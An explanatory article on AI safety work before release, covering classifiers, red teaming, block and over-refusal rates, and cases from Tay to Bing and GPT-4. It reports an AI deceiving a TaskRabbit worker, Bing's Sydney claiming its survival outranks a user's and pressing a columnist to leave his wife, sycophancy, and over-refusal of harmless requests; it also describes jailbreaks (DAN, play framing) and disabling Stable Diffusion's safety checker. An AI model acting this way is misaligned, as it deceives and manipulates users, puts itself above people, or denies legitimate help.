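# Safety concerns about chatbots and image and video generators, and how they changed what developers do before release

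## Chatbots, image and video generators, and the safety work done before release

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. An image generator makes a picture from a written description, and a video generator makes a moving clip, often with sound. Since 2016 these systems have grown from research demonstrations into everyday products, and worries have grown about fake sexual images of real people, impersonation, deception around elections, flattery, emotional dependence and help with violence. Developers respond partly through pre-release safety work, which is everything they do to find and reduce harm before a model or feature reaches the public. Journalists, courts, regulators and legislators have pressed them to do more of it. It is often hard to tell from outside whether that pressure produced the changes or whether developers would have made them anyway for reasons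 of cost, competition or their own plans.

### How the models work

A chatbot runs on a language model, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers build the model in two stages. In the first, a training program shows the model a passage of text, hides what follows, and has it assign a probability to every possible next word. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. After billions or trillions of examples and weeks or months of computing, the model can continue almost any text fluently. It will continue threats as well as recipes, because the training text contains both and this stage of training doesn't reward truth or kindness.

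The second stage uses human feedback. People rate the model's answers, and further training shifts the weights towards the kind of answer that people rate highly. This turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions, and developers also use this stage to teach it to decline certain requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, lists human error and bias among the limits of this feedback and names sycophancy as one well-known result. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with users instead of telling them what is true or good for them.

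Most image and video generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers take captioned pictures and add varying amounts of random noise, like television static, up to enough to hide the picture completely. The model learns to estimate the noise in each picture, using the caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, has the model estimate the noise, removes part of it, and repeats this many times until an image is left. A text encoder converts the user's words into numbers that guide each step towards the description. Video generators work in much the same way, but the model removes noise from a whole block of frames together, which helps keep a face or a room the same from one moment to the next.

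A diffusion model normally combines what it has learned about faces, bodies, clothes and places rather than looking up a stored picture, so it can produce a scene that no training image shows. This ability makes the model useful, but it also limits what a developer can achieve by cleaning the training data.

### Where a developer can reduce harm

Safety work starts with the training data. Developers use classifiers, which are models that sort material into allowed and disallowed, to remove what they do not want the model to learn from. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They trained the same image model on datasets with different shares of unsafe images, then generated 10,000 images with each version, nine-tenths of them from prompts meant to draw out unsafe content. When 9.6% of the training images were unsafe, 26.4% of the generated images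 were unsafe. With no unsafe training images, the figure was still 16.6%. When the researchers removed every training image that any of four classifiers flagged, it fell only to 13.6%, which suggests that the model assembles unsafe scenes out of individually harmless parts.

Filtering gave limited protection without measurably reducing image quality. It worked best against nudity and sexual content, which a model needs examples to draw, and did little against hate or self-harm, where the harm depends more on context. Further training on harmless pictures raised the cleanest model's figure from 16.6% back up to 25.3%. Friedrich and colleagues could not legally test for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is sexual imagery of children, including AI-generated imagery, so these figures do not directly apply to it. Filtering text also has mixed results. According to *Open Technical Problems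 in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), removing a whole scientific field from the data gives fairly durable protection, but removing examples of a tendency such as toxicity does not.

Developers next collect disallowed requests and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), and train the model to refuse them. This works well for plain requests but less well for those unlike the training examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes several such gaps: requests in languages that are rare in the training data, in cipher, or in the past tense, and harmful tasks that a user splits into innocent-looking steps. Developers need an example of a failure before they can train against it, so they tend to lag behind the people looking for new ones.

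Developers also check the requests a model receives and the images it produces. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes one check that reads the request before the system makes an image and another that examines the finished image before the user receives it. Blocking a request early saves the computing needed to make the image, but innocent words can lead to a bad result. The image check judges the result whatever the wording was. OpenAI tested both on 685 rule-breaking images that it had produced with deliberately difficult prompts. The prompt check caught 77.2% of them, the image check 87.3%, and the two together 96.1%. If the checks had failed independently, about 2.9% of the images would have passed both. The actual figure was 3.9%, so the checks tend to miss some of the same images, but using both is still much better than using either alone.

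Some harms are not visible in the output itself. An output check can recognise nudity in an image, but it cannot tell whether the person shown consented. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), which covers a video generator, acknowledges that some deceptive content depends heavily on context and is hard for classifiers to detect. Emotional reliance on a chatbot, meaning dependence on it for comfort or company at the expense of the user's life or relationships, can also build up over weeks in which each reply looks harmless.

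A developer can also restrict who uses a system and for what. In a staged release, the developer gives access in steps, by model size or by group of users, to learn about harm before widening access, although a small first group may behave very differently from the public. OpenAI first opened Sora 2 by invitation, and it barred video uploads and uploaded images of photorealistic people. Blocking a feature is less precise than using a classifier but more reliable, because nobody has to judge each request.

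By contrast, anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall them. Users can then remove the checks on prompts and outputs, or train the model to stop refusing requests. The main protection left is that the model never learned the material filtered out of its training data.

The last safeguard is monitoring after release, which a developer has to build beforehand. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes automated review for biological misuse, backed by human reviewers, and suspension of some accounts that show a repeated pattern. Such review can detect a pattern across many requests that no single check would flag, but usually only after some harm has occurred. It also cannot follow a file that leaves the service. Watermarks and C2PA metadata, a signed record of origin attached to a media file, are meant to narrow that gap.

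### Red teaming and system cards

Developers find many of these weaknesses by red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system produce harmful output so that developers can fix the flaws that allow it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy, and follows the idea through the Cold War into computer security. The paper argues that AI developers have narrowed the idea. Traditional red teams also ask whether a plan is sound, whereas AI red teams mostly attack a finished model and pay less attention to the product around it or the people who will use it. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 22 practitioners, also found that context and the particular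 user tend to be overlooked.

A team that spends its time trying to extract forbidden images will find holes in the image filter. It is much less likely to notice that lonely users are growing attached to a chatbot, because those users aren't attacking anything. Finding no problems is also weak evidence of safety, since the result depends on who was on the team, how long they had and what access they got.

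Developers usually publish the results of safety tests in a system card, a document released with a model that describes its risks, the tests run on it and the safeguards added. For Sora 2, OpenAI gathered thousands of hostile prompts through red teaming and turned them into an automatic test. The figures in the card are scores on that test. System cards are among the best public evidence of what a developer did before release, but the developer writes them, chooses the test and decides which numbers to publish.

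### The block rate and the over-refusal rate

Two numbers describe how well a safeguard works:

block rate = disallowed requests or outputs that the safeguards stop ÷ all disallowed requests or outputs

over-refusal rate = harmless requests or outputs that the safeguards stop by mistake ÷ all harmless requests or outputs

A hypothetical example shows how they change together. A classifier gives every request a risk score from 0 to 100, and the developer blocks any request that scores above a chosen threshold. The test set contains 100 disallowed requests and 900 harmless ones.

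| Threshold | Disallowed requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped | Block rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 70 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 70% | 1% |
| 50 | 90 of 100 | 72 of 900 | 90% | 8% |

Every request that scores above 80 also scores above 50, so lowering the threshold from 80 to 50 can only increase the number of blocked requests. Unless the classifier separates the two groups perfectly, some of the additional blocked requests will be harmless. In real use, the harmless share of these additional blocks is larger than in the table, because disallowed requests are a much smaller share of the total. If one request in a thousand is disallowed, the lower threshold blocks 200 more disallowed requests per million, along with about 70,000 more harmless ones. Developers may hesitate to tighten a filter because it would block so many more harmless requests.

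The system card for Sora 2 reports the share of harmful material that is blocked and the share of harmless material that gets through. The rest of the harmless material is wrongly blocked, and its share is the over-refusal rate. Of the six categories, self-harm has both the highest block rate, 99.7%, and the highest over-refusal rate, 5.4%. For extremism and hate, the figures are 96.8% and 0.9%. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared add-on defences for chatbots and found a similar pattern. The most cautious defences stopped more harmful requests but also refused more safe ones.

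The trade-off between refusing harmless prompts and answering harmful ones applies within a single system, but it can disappear when systems are compared, because some developers train better than others. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open-weight chatbots and found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. On one test, Qwen-2.5-7B refused only 0.8% of the harmless prompts and answered 0.16% of the harmful ones unsafely, while Airavata-7B refused 40.7% and answered 11.7% unsafely. Much over-refusal seems to be a reaction to surface wording. For example, one model refused to respond to a user who had written that they were proud to be Jewish.

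A block rate can also mislead on its own. ChatGPT Images 2.0 has a "thinking" mode that is better at turning a bad request into an acceptable picture. The checks caught only 87.5% of rule-breaking images in that mode, compared with 96.1% in the standard mode. Yet the share of test images that ended safely was practically the same (99.2% in thinking mode and 99.1% in standard mode), because the model made far fewer bad images in thinking mode. The cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 don't give an over-refusal rate, so when the share of unsafe images that reach the user falls from one version to the next, an outsider cannot tell how much of the fall comes from better classifiers and how much from a tighter threshold.

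### Pressure, competition and how to tell what caused a change

Companies make business decisions about where to set the threshold, how long to test and whether to release at all, and others try to influence those decisions in several ways. Press coverage and public outcry work fastest because they threaten a company's reputation, but they have no legal force and attention fades. A lawsuit can lead to damages and make internal documents public, though it may take years, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that courts may struggle to trace an injury to one design choice when developers, app makers and users all contributed to it. Regulators can issue binding orders to individual companies under existing law. Legislators can pass new laws that bind many companies at once, but this usually takes years, while the models improve from month to month. Staff and outside testers can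 protest by resigning, speaking publicly or refusing to take part, and they often know which tests the company skipped.

Competition mostly discourages safety work before release, because a developer that holds back a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival. The harm from an unsafe model often falls on people who never used it. Non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without that person's agreement, harms the person shown but may not affect the developer at all. Over-refusal, by contrast, directly annoys paying users. Competition can occasionally favour caution, for instance when a company wants to sell to schools or banks, but not reliably.

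Three checks help to decide whether pressure caused a particular change.

1. Did the change follow the event? The answer depends on the kind of safeguard. A developer can lower a threshold or extend a list of blocked words within hours, whereas better data filtering may require a new training run of weeks or months. A newly trained model that appears three days after a scandal was already on its way. With laws the order can be reversed, because companies often adapt before a law takes effect, so the date to compare is the one on which they could see it coming.

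2. Did the developer name the event as its reason? An explicit statement is good evidence, particularly in a court filing or a settlement with a regulator. Silence counts for less, since a company facing a lawsuit has every reason not to connect a new safeguard with an old failure.

3. Is there a rival explanation? The feature may have cost too much to run, a competitor may have made it pointless, or the developer may have announced the change before the trouble began.

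In a hypothetical case, a newspaper reports that an app is copying the voices of living singers, and a week later the developer removes the voice feature. If the developer cites the report in its announcement, and the feature was popular and cheap to run, the outcry is the most likely cause of the removal. If the developer cites only new priorities, and the feature had been losing money for a year, the report may have affected little more than the timing.

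## Withheld and openly released models, 2016 to 2022

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft put Tay, a chatbot that wrote like a cheerful young American woman, on Twitter. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, described it as an experiment in real-time machine learning, meaning that the bot changed in response to what people wrote to it. Twitter users exploited this. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay began parroting offensive messages within hours and later produced its own. International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* (2016) describes racist, sexist and xenophobic slurs. Microsoft took the bot offline within 24 hours.

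In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft said it had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested Tay before release, but had overlooked the specific attack that a coordinated group of users made. The tests aimed to make conversations with Tay pleasant, which may be why they did not cover hostile users. Microsoft apologised and said it would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. It also concluded that developers have to improve such systems step by step and often in public. Lee (2016), in *Tay*, noted that the apology did not explain the vulnerability, so other developers could learn little from it. On 30 March, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally put the bot back on Twitter during testing, and it posted about drugs.

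Microsoft acted within a day, without any regulator intervening, and named the abusive posts as its reason, so there is little doubt that they caused the withdrawal.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

Three years later OpenAI, then still a non-profit research laboratory, worried that people could do harm with a model that worked as intended. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI had trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. GPT-2 could continue an opening sentence for a page or more, but it also repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water. Even on familiar topics such as Brexit, only about half of its attempts were reasonable.

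OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four feared misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse or fakery on social media, and automated spam and phishing. The company therefore released a paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It called the decision an experiment and conceded that some other researchers could reproduce the work, but expected that withholding these materials would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

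In February OpenAI had promised only to return to the subject in six months. In May it adopted a staged release by model size.

| Date (2019) | Weights in the model released | What OpenAI did alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Published the paper |
| May | 355 million | Gave selected partners the two larger models and published sample outputs for research on detection |
| August | 774 million | Published a standard legal agreement for sharing models between organisations |
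| November | 1.5 billion | Published a detector for GPT-2 text |

(OpenAI at first gave the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million, and both sets of figures appear in writing from the time.)

OpenAI's partners at Cornell University studied how convincing readers found GPT-2's text. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had chosen which of the model's samples to show, as a propagandist would, so the 72% reflects a person working with GPT-2 rather than the model's typical output. In a later survey, readers gave the 355-million-parameter model a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small last increase as a reason to release the full model. But a developer who compares each model only with the previous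 one can find every increase small even when the total increase is large.

Machine-written text was difficult to detect. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used on its own. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. If, for example, a program wrote 1% of a million posts, a detector that was wrong about 5% of posts of either kind would flag 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also 49,500 human ones, so more than four in five of the flagged posts would be human-written. With an error rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly flag only 990 human posts. Text from larger models was harder to detect, and training a model further on a particular kind of text also reduced detection accuracy.

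OpenAI also asked terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies to look for ways GPT-2 could be misused. They trained the model further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material and showed that it could then write propaganda for each position. By November, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of actual misuse, only some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

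### Precaution or publicity

MIT Technology Review reported in August 2019 that some researchers thought the delay a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. A critic quoted in Wikipedia's *GPT 2* compared the model to Photoshop, which the critic said had done society little harm because everybody knows that people can fake pictures with it. That is a good argument for telling the public what text generators can do, which OpenAI did, but a weaker one for publishing the weights. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), on the machine-learning site fast.ai, made a case for release without claiming to settle the question, and argued that judging misuse takes people from several fields who know the history of earlier technologies.

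Critics could also point to OpenGPT-2, a copy of GPT-2 that outsiders published in August 2019 using about $50,000 worth of computing. A state or a well-funded propaganda group could easily have paid that, but many of the academics who wanted to study the model could not.

The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold the full model, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. Other developers' behaviour is better evidence for withholding it. Hugging Face took a similar approach, as did the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI with their text generator, Grover. The start-up AI21 Labs published only a version about the size of the models already available. OpenAI reported in August that it had spoken to more than five groups that had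 reproduced GPT-2. None of them had published a full-sized copy by then.

By November other developers had released larger models, so the final stage of the GPT-2 release gave the public few new capabilities. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan so that later developers would have a complete example to learn from.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aim as buying time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. It also warns that because the developer decides who gets early access, outside auditors may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results. It proposes that a neutral board choose the early users instead.

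The absence of clear misuse over nine months could mean either that the delay worked or that the danger was small. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely once the generated text was more reliable, which suggests that withholding GPT-2 was more practice for later models than a response to an immediate danger. No law required the delay. OpenAI had written in its charter nearly a year earlier that it expected safety concerns to reduce what it published, so its own plans explain the decision better than outside pressure does. OpenAI may also have welcomed the attention, but that doesn't show its concern was insincere.

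### The DALL·E 2 preview

OpenAI changed its release method with GPT-3 in 2020, keeping the weights on its own servers and giving vetted developers and companies access to the model there. This let it watch for abuse and cut off access. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) points out that OpenAI knew GPT-3 disproportionately associated Muslims with violence, and that commercial customers were using the model while scholars were still testing it for bias.

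OpenAI was more cautious with DALL·E 2, an image generator that it previewed in April 2022. That February, it had invited 23 outside researchers to red team the system. One of their main suggestions was to limit the first release to trusted users, and OpenAI followed it. Only about 400 employees, board members and selected academics and artists had access at first, and they could not use the images commercially. Everyone else joined a waiting list.

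Before any of this, OpenAI had filtered the training data, hundreds of millions of captioned images. Staff gathered a few hundred examples of images to remove and images to keep, trained classifiers to recognise violent and sexual images, and improved the classifiers by having people label difficult cases. They set the threshold to catch nearly all the bad images, although this meant losing many harmless ones, and the filtering removed about 5% of the data. OpenAI explained that it is much easier to teach a model more later than to make it forget.

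To measure the effect, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image model, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit or violent content. But when given the prompt "a ceo", it produced almost only images of men. The filter had cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14%, but of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised settings more often than men, and that the classifiers might be biased.

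It corrected for this by making some of the remaining images count for more in training. Another classifier estimated the probability p that an image came from the unfiltered dataset rather than the filtered one, and the image received this weight:

weight = p ÷ (1 − p)

An image with a p of 0.8 therefore counted four times. After the correction, each word's frequency was within about 1% of its level before filtering.

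OpenAI also wanted to stop the model from copying its training images. It ran 50,000 captions from the training data through an earlier version and found a few hundred copies, mostly of simple graphics that appeared there many times in slightly different forms. Removing near-duplicates shrank the dataset by almost a quarter. The retrained model produced no copies in the same test, and human judges slightly preferred its pictures.

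The live service also had filters that rejected requests for violent, sexual or political content. OpenAI asked early users not to share photorealistic images that included faces. During the preview, it also began rejecting uploaded pictures with realistic faces and attempts to create a recognisable image of a public figure.

OpenAI published an early system card, "Risks and Limitations", with the preview. In a passage reproduced by the AI Incident Database, OpenAI warned that without sufficient guardrails, people could use such models to make many kinds of deceptive content and weaken trust in genuine images. It also described ways around its filters, such as asking for ketchup to get something that looks like blood, and acknowledged that even a harmless preview might encourage others to invest in the same technology.

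*DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported in May that users had made more than 3 million images. OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations. These figures count only what the systems noticed, so they are not a block rate, and they come from a small group of users that OpenAI had largely picked for their trustworthiness.

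### Which limits OpenAI lifted

In May 2022, OpenAI began admitting up to 1,000 people a week to DALL·E. On 20 July, it announced in *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) that it would invite a million people from the waiting list and allow commercial use. That month it also changed how the system handled requests for a person of unspecified race or gender, because early users had flagged biased images. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

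In September 2022 OpenAI dropped the waiting list for DALL·E. By then more than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million images a day, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). The same month OpenAI began letting users upload and edit pictures of real people's faces if they had consent, but it still banned making likenesses of public figures.

The company's stated reason was that it had learned from real use and improved its filters and its detection of misuse. This is plausible, but competition also played a part. Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox in the spring that some OpenAI researchers were keen to release DALL·E 2 because they saw others catching up. In August, one of those competitors released a model more openly than OpenAI had.

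### Stable Diffusion and the argument over open models

On 22 August 2022 the London company Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that academic researchers in Munich and the company Runway had developed with its support. The model was small enough to run on a good home computer. Its training images came from LAION-5B, a public collection in which researchers later found child sexual abuse material. Stability AI had staged the release, first offering the model on a server. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), somebody leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted release.

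Stable Diffusion had a safeguard against sexual images. A separate program, called the safety checker, converted each finished picture into a list of numbers and compared it with stored lists for a set of sexual concepts. If the match was close enough, it replaced the picture with a black one. But the checker ran on the user's own machine, so the user could switch it off by changing a few lines of code, without making the model work any less well. OpenAI's users could not do this, because the checks on DALL·E 2 ran on OpenAI's servers. Stability AI's licence prohibited various harmful uses, but the company could not see what people made on their own machines or stop them from using the model.

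Users could also add abilities that the model lacked. The same month, Google researchers published DreamBooth, a method for teaching an image generator to draw a particular person or object from just three to five photographs. Hobbyists soon adapted it to Stable Diffusion. Anyone with a few pictures of a neighbour or former partner could then produce new ones, including the kinds that OpenAI's rules prohibited.

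In November 2022 Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Many users complained that the new version drew people badly, and in December the company responded by loosening the filter for version 2.1. The original model remained available throughout, so anyone who disliked the filtered version could keep using the old one.

Supporters of open release argued that researchers could examine the model directly instead of relying on what a company chose to publish, and that artists and programmers could adapt it without asking permission. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* had noted that open release of language models can help speakers of languages with too little text to train a model of their own. The main objection was that the people most exposed to fake sexual images had no say in a release that nobody could undo.

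The release of Stable Diffusion in August 2022 shifted the argument for restricting image generators from preventing access to making it less easy. OpenAI's delay of GPT-2 had delayed access to its abilities by some months because reproducing the model took money and skill. Now a determined abuser could download a capable image model for free, whatever the restrictions on DALL·E 2. Restrictions still made abuse harder for people who would not install software or learn to use it, and companies still had reasons to care what their own services produced.

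It is less clear how far Stable Diffusion influenced OpenAI. Competition may have brought forward a step that was coming anyway. OpenAI ended its waiting list five weeks after the weights came out, but it had already announced in July that it would admit a million people, and it did not mention its rival. OpenAI did not abandon its safeguards, and a year later it extended the data filtering and lists of blocked words for the next version, as its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes.

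### Meta withdraws Galactica

Meta's Galactica had a different problem: it made things up. Meta trained the language model on 48 million scientific papers, textbooks and other reference works, and released its weights and a public demonstration on 15 November 2022. The company advertised it as able to summarise research, write encyclopedia articles and solve mathematical problems.

Scientists who tried the demonstration found that it confidently wrote nonsense. It invented papers and credited them to real researchers, and it produced an encyclopedia article on the history of bears in space. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, tested it on subjects he knew and objected that its answers were wrong or biased but sounded authoritative. Meta had warned on the website that language models can make things up and that users should check their output. This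 warning was at odds with the offer to write scientific articles, because readers who need such articles are often the least able to check them.

Meta took the Galactica demonstration down on 17 November. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, complained that people could no longer have fun by casually misusing it. As with Tay, the withdrawal followed public criticism within days, and no regulator was involved. Meta left the weights available for download, so people could still use the model, though less easily. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, whose answers also included made-up information.

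## ChatGPT, Bing and the first order from a regulator, 2022 to 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. The model behind it, GPT-3.5, was not much more capable than models that developers could already pay OpenAI to use, but anyone with an account could type into a chat window and keep asking follow-up questions. A million people signed up within five days, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that 100 million used the service in January 2023. OpenAI later told Italy's data protection authority that it had not planned or foreseen a major consumer product, according to the authority's decision on the case, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). OpenAI also said that it had warned users from the start, in pop-up windows, that ChatGPT could get facts wrong and occasionally produce harmful instructions or biased content.

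### The first complaints

Many of the people misled by ChatGPT were its own users, whereas most of the harms OpenAI had feared from GPT-2 involved people who set out to deceive others. ChatGPT produced false statements as fluently as true ones, perhaps partly because the people who rated its answers in training preferred confident wrong answers to admissions of ignorance on subjects they did not know.

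Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned answers written with ChatGPT on 5 December 2022. Too many of these answers were wrong but looked right, and volunteers could not check them as fast as users posted them. In June 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited fake court decisions generated by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real and received a false confirmation.

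Users also found ways to get the chatbot to break its rules within days. Some asked it to write a scene in a play in which a character explains something the rules prohibited. Others pasted in a long prompt describing DAN, short for "do anything now", a character with no restrictions, and told ChatGPT to answer as DAN. OpenAI trained later versions to resist the popular prompts, and users wrote new ones.

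Teachers worried that students would use ChatGPT to cheat. New York City's schools blocked it on their networks in January 2023 and dropped the ban in May. OpenAI released a detector for machine-written text on 31 January, but in OpenAI's own tests it recognised only 26% of such text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. At those rates, if a chatbot wrote 20 of 100 essays, the detector would flag about five of the 20 and about seven of the 80 written by people. OpenAI withdrew the detector in July because of its low accuracy.

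Employers as well as individuals complained about privacy. OpenAI could use conversations to improve its models unless the user opted out, and people were pasting in confidential work. JPMorgan Chase restricted its staff's use of ChatGPT in February, and Samsung did the same in the spring after engineers entered company source code.

### Bing's long conversations

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft opened a preview of a chatbot inside its search engine, Bing. It ran on a newer OpenAI model than ChatGPT did. Microsoft hoped it would win searches from Google, which had announced its own chatbot, Bard, the day before.

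Within a week, users were posting strange exchanges. In one, the chatbot insisted that the year was 2022 and scolded the user who corrected it. In another, it told Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich who had published its hidden instructions, that it ranked its own survival above his. The best-known conversation lasted about two hours and was with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, who published it on 16 February. Roose asked about the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", and the chatbot, using its internal code name, Sydney, described fantasies of hacking computers and spreading misinformation. Then, without being asked, it declared that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife, and it kept returning to this when he changed the subject. Roose acknowledged that he had pushed the chatbot towards odd topics.

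The exchange made news around the world. Many reports treated the chatbot as a person with hidden wishes, which did little to explain the fault. A language model continues the text it is given, and a long conversation about a machine's secret desires resembles a lot of fiction.

Microsoft had already written on 15 February that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or lead it into a tone the company had not intended. On 17 February it limited users to 50 exchanges a day and five per conversation, after which they had to start a new, empty one. Many users complained that the product had become dull, and on 21 February Microsoft raised the limits to 60 a day and six per conversation. In March it let users choose between more creative and more precise answers, and by June the limits were 300 a day and 30 per conversation.

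The cap came one day after Roose's article, and the press attention almost certainly hastened it. But Microsoft gave long conversations as the reason, and it had identified that problem before the article appeared. Saving money on the extra computing that long conversations need is an unlikely motive, because Microsoft began raising the limit after four days.

### Why short tests missed it

The model writes each reply by processing Microsoft's hidden instructions together with the conversation so far. At the first question, the instructions make up most of that text. After an hour, the conversation is far longer than the instructions, and the model has written much of it. An odd reply becomes part of the text that the model continues, which makes another more likely. A test made of separate questions covers only the start of a conversation, however many questions it includes, because each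 one begins a new conversation.

Microsoft had designed the chatbot for search, where most people want an answer and then leave. On 15 February it admitted that it had not fully envisaged people chatting for entertainment. By its count, about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. A tester who sampled 200 typical conversations would see about two that long, while a million conversations with the public would include about 10,000. Ratings of single answers did not reveal the problem either, since 71% of users' ratings in the first week were positive.

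Microsoft had earlier tried versions of the chatbot in India, and in November 2022 a user complained on the company's support forum about rude replies from "Sydney". The New York Times reported in 2024 that some of these trials had included an early version of GPT-4 that a joint Microsoft and OpenAI safety board had not yet reviewed. Microsoft treated the chatbot's declarations of love mainly as a problem with its tone. The concern that users might welcome such declarations and come to rely on a chatbot emotionally drew wide attention only later.

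### The testing of GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running on the model. The public had therefore been using a version of it for five weeks before OpenAI published the system card for GPT-4.

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. According to its system card, OpenAI then spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements, a period against which later models were compared when they received less time. More than 50 outside experts took part, from fields including cybersecurity, chemistry, biological and nuclear risk, disinformation, law, education and health care. OpenAI conceded that its selection favoured people from English-speaking Western countries and academic backgrounds.

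They found that the early model could shorten research for someone seeking information about weapons, especially a person without scientific training, although it made errors and could not supply materials or laboratory skill. It was useful for drafting deceptive emails and explaining flaws in code, but unreliable at finding and exploiting new flaws. The card also warned that false statements can become more dangerous as a model improves, because users who find it usually right stop checking its answers.

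The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves and acquire money or computing power without human help, and found them ineffective at it. In one exercise, the model messaged a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out of websites. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. The group did not have the final model and did not train the early versions further for these tasks, so GPT-4 may have been more capable than the tests showed.

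To improve GPT-4's refusals, OpenAI used the model itself as a grader. The grader received a prompt, an answer and a written set of rules, and sorted the answer into classes such as a proper refusal, an evasive one or disallowed content. OpenAI then trained the model further, rewarding it for refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. OpenAI reported that the finished model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, and followed company policy 29% more often on sensitive subjects such as medical advice.

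The 82% is a relative reduction. If GPT-3.5 had answered 40 of 100 such requests, GPT-4 would have answered about seven. OpenAI measured it using its own prompts, and the system card gave no matching figure for how often the model refused harmless requests. Users found working jailbreaks within days of the release. Still, the improvement was large. Most of the work predated the public complaints about ChatGPT and Bing, so OpenAI's own plans explain the improvement better than the complaints do.

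### The call for a pause

OpenAI had also asked forecasters how the release might speed up competition between developers. They predicted that waiting another six months would slow that competition. In an open letter dated 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Elon Musk, who was then setting up his own AI company.

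The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues objected that the letter focused on imagined future minds and neglected people already being harmed by existing systems. They wanted rules on transparency and liability instead. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, thought a pause would work only if governments imposed it, which he believed would be harmful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, thought six months was far too short. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the letter lacked technical detail and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time.

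The letter had no legal force, and no major laboratory announced a pause in response. The White House obtained promises on safety testing that July, but by then one regulator had used an existing law.

### Italy stops ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of payment cards belonging to some paying subscribers, 440 of them possibly in Italy. OpenAI fixed it the same day. Press reports of the leak prompted the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, to investigate.

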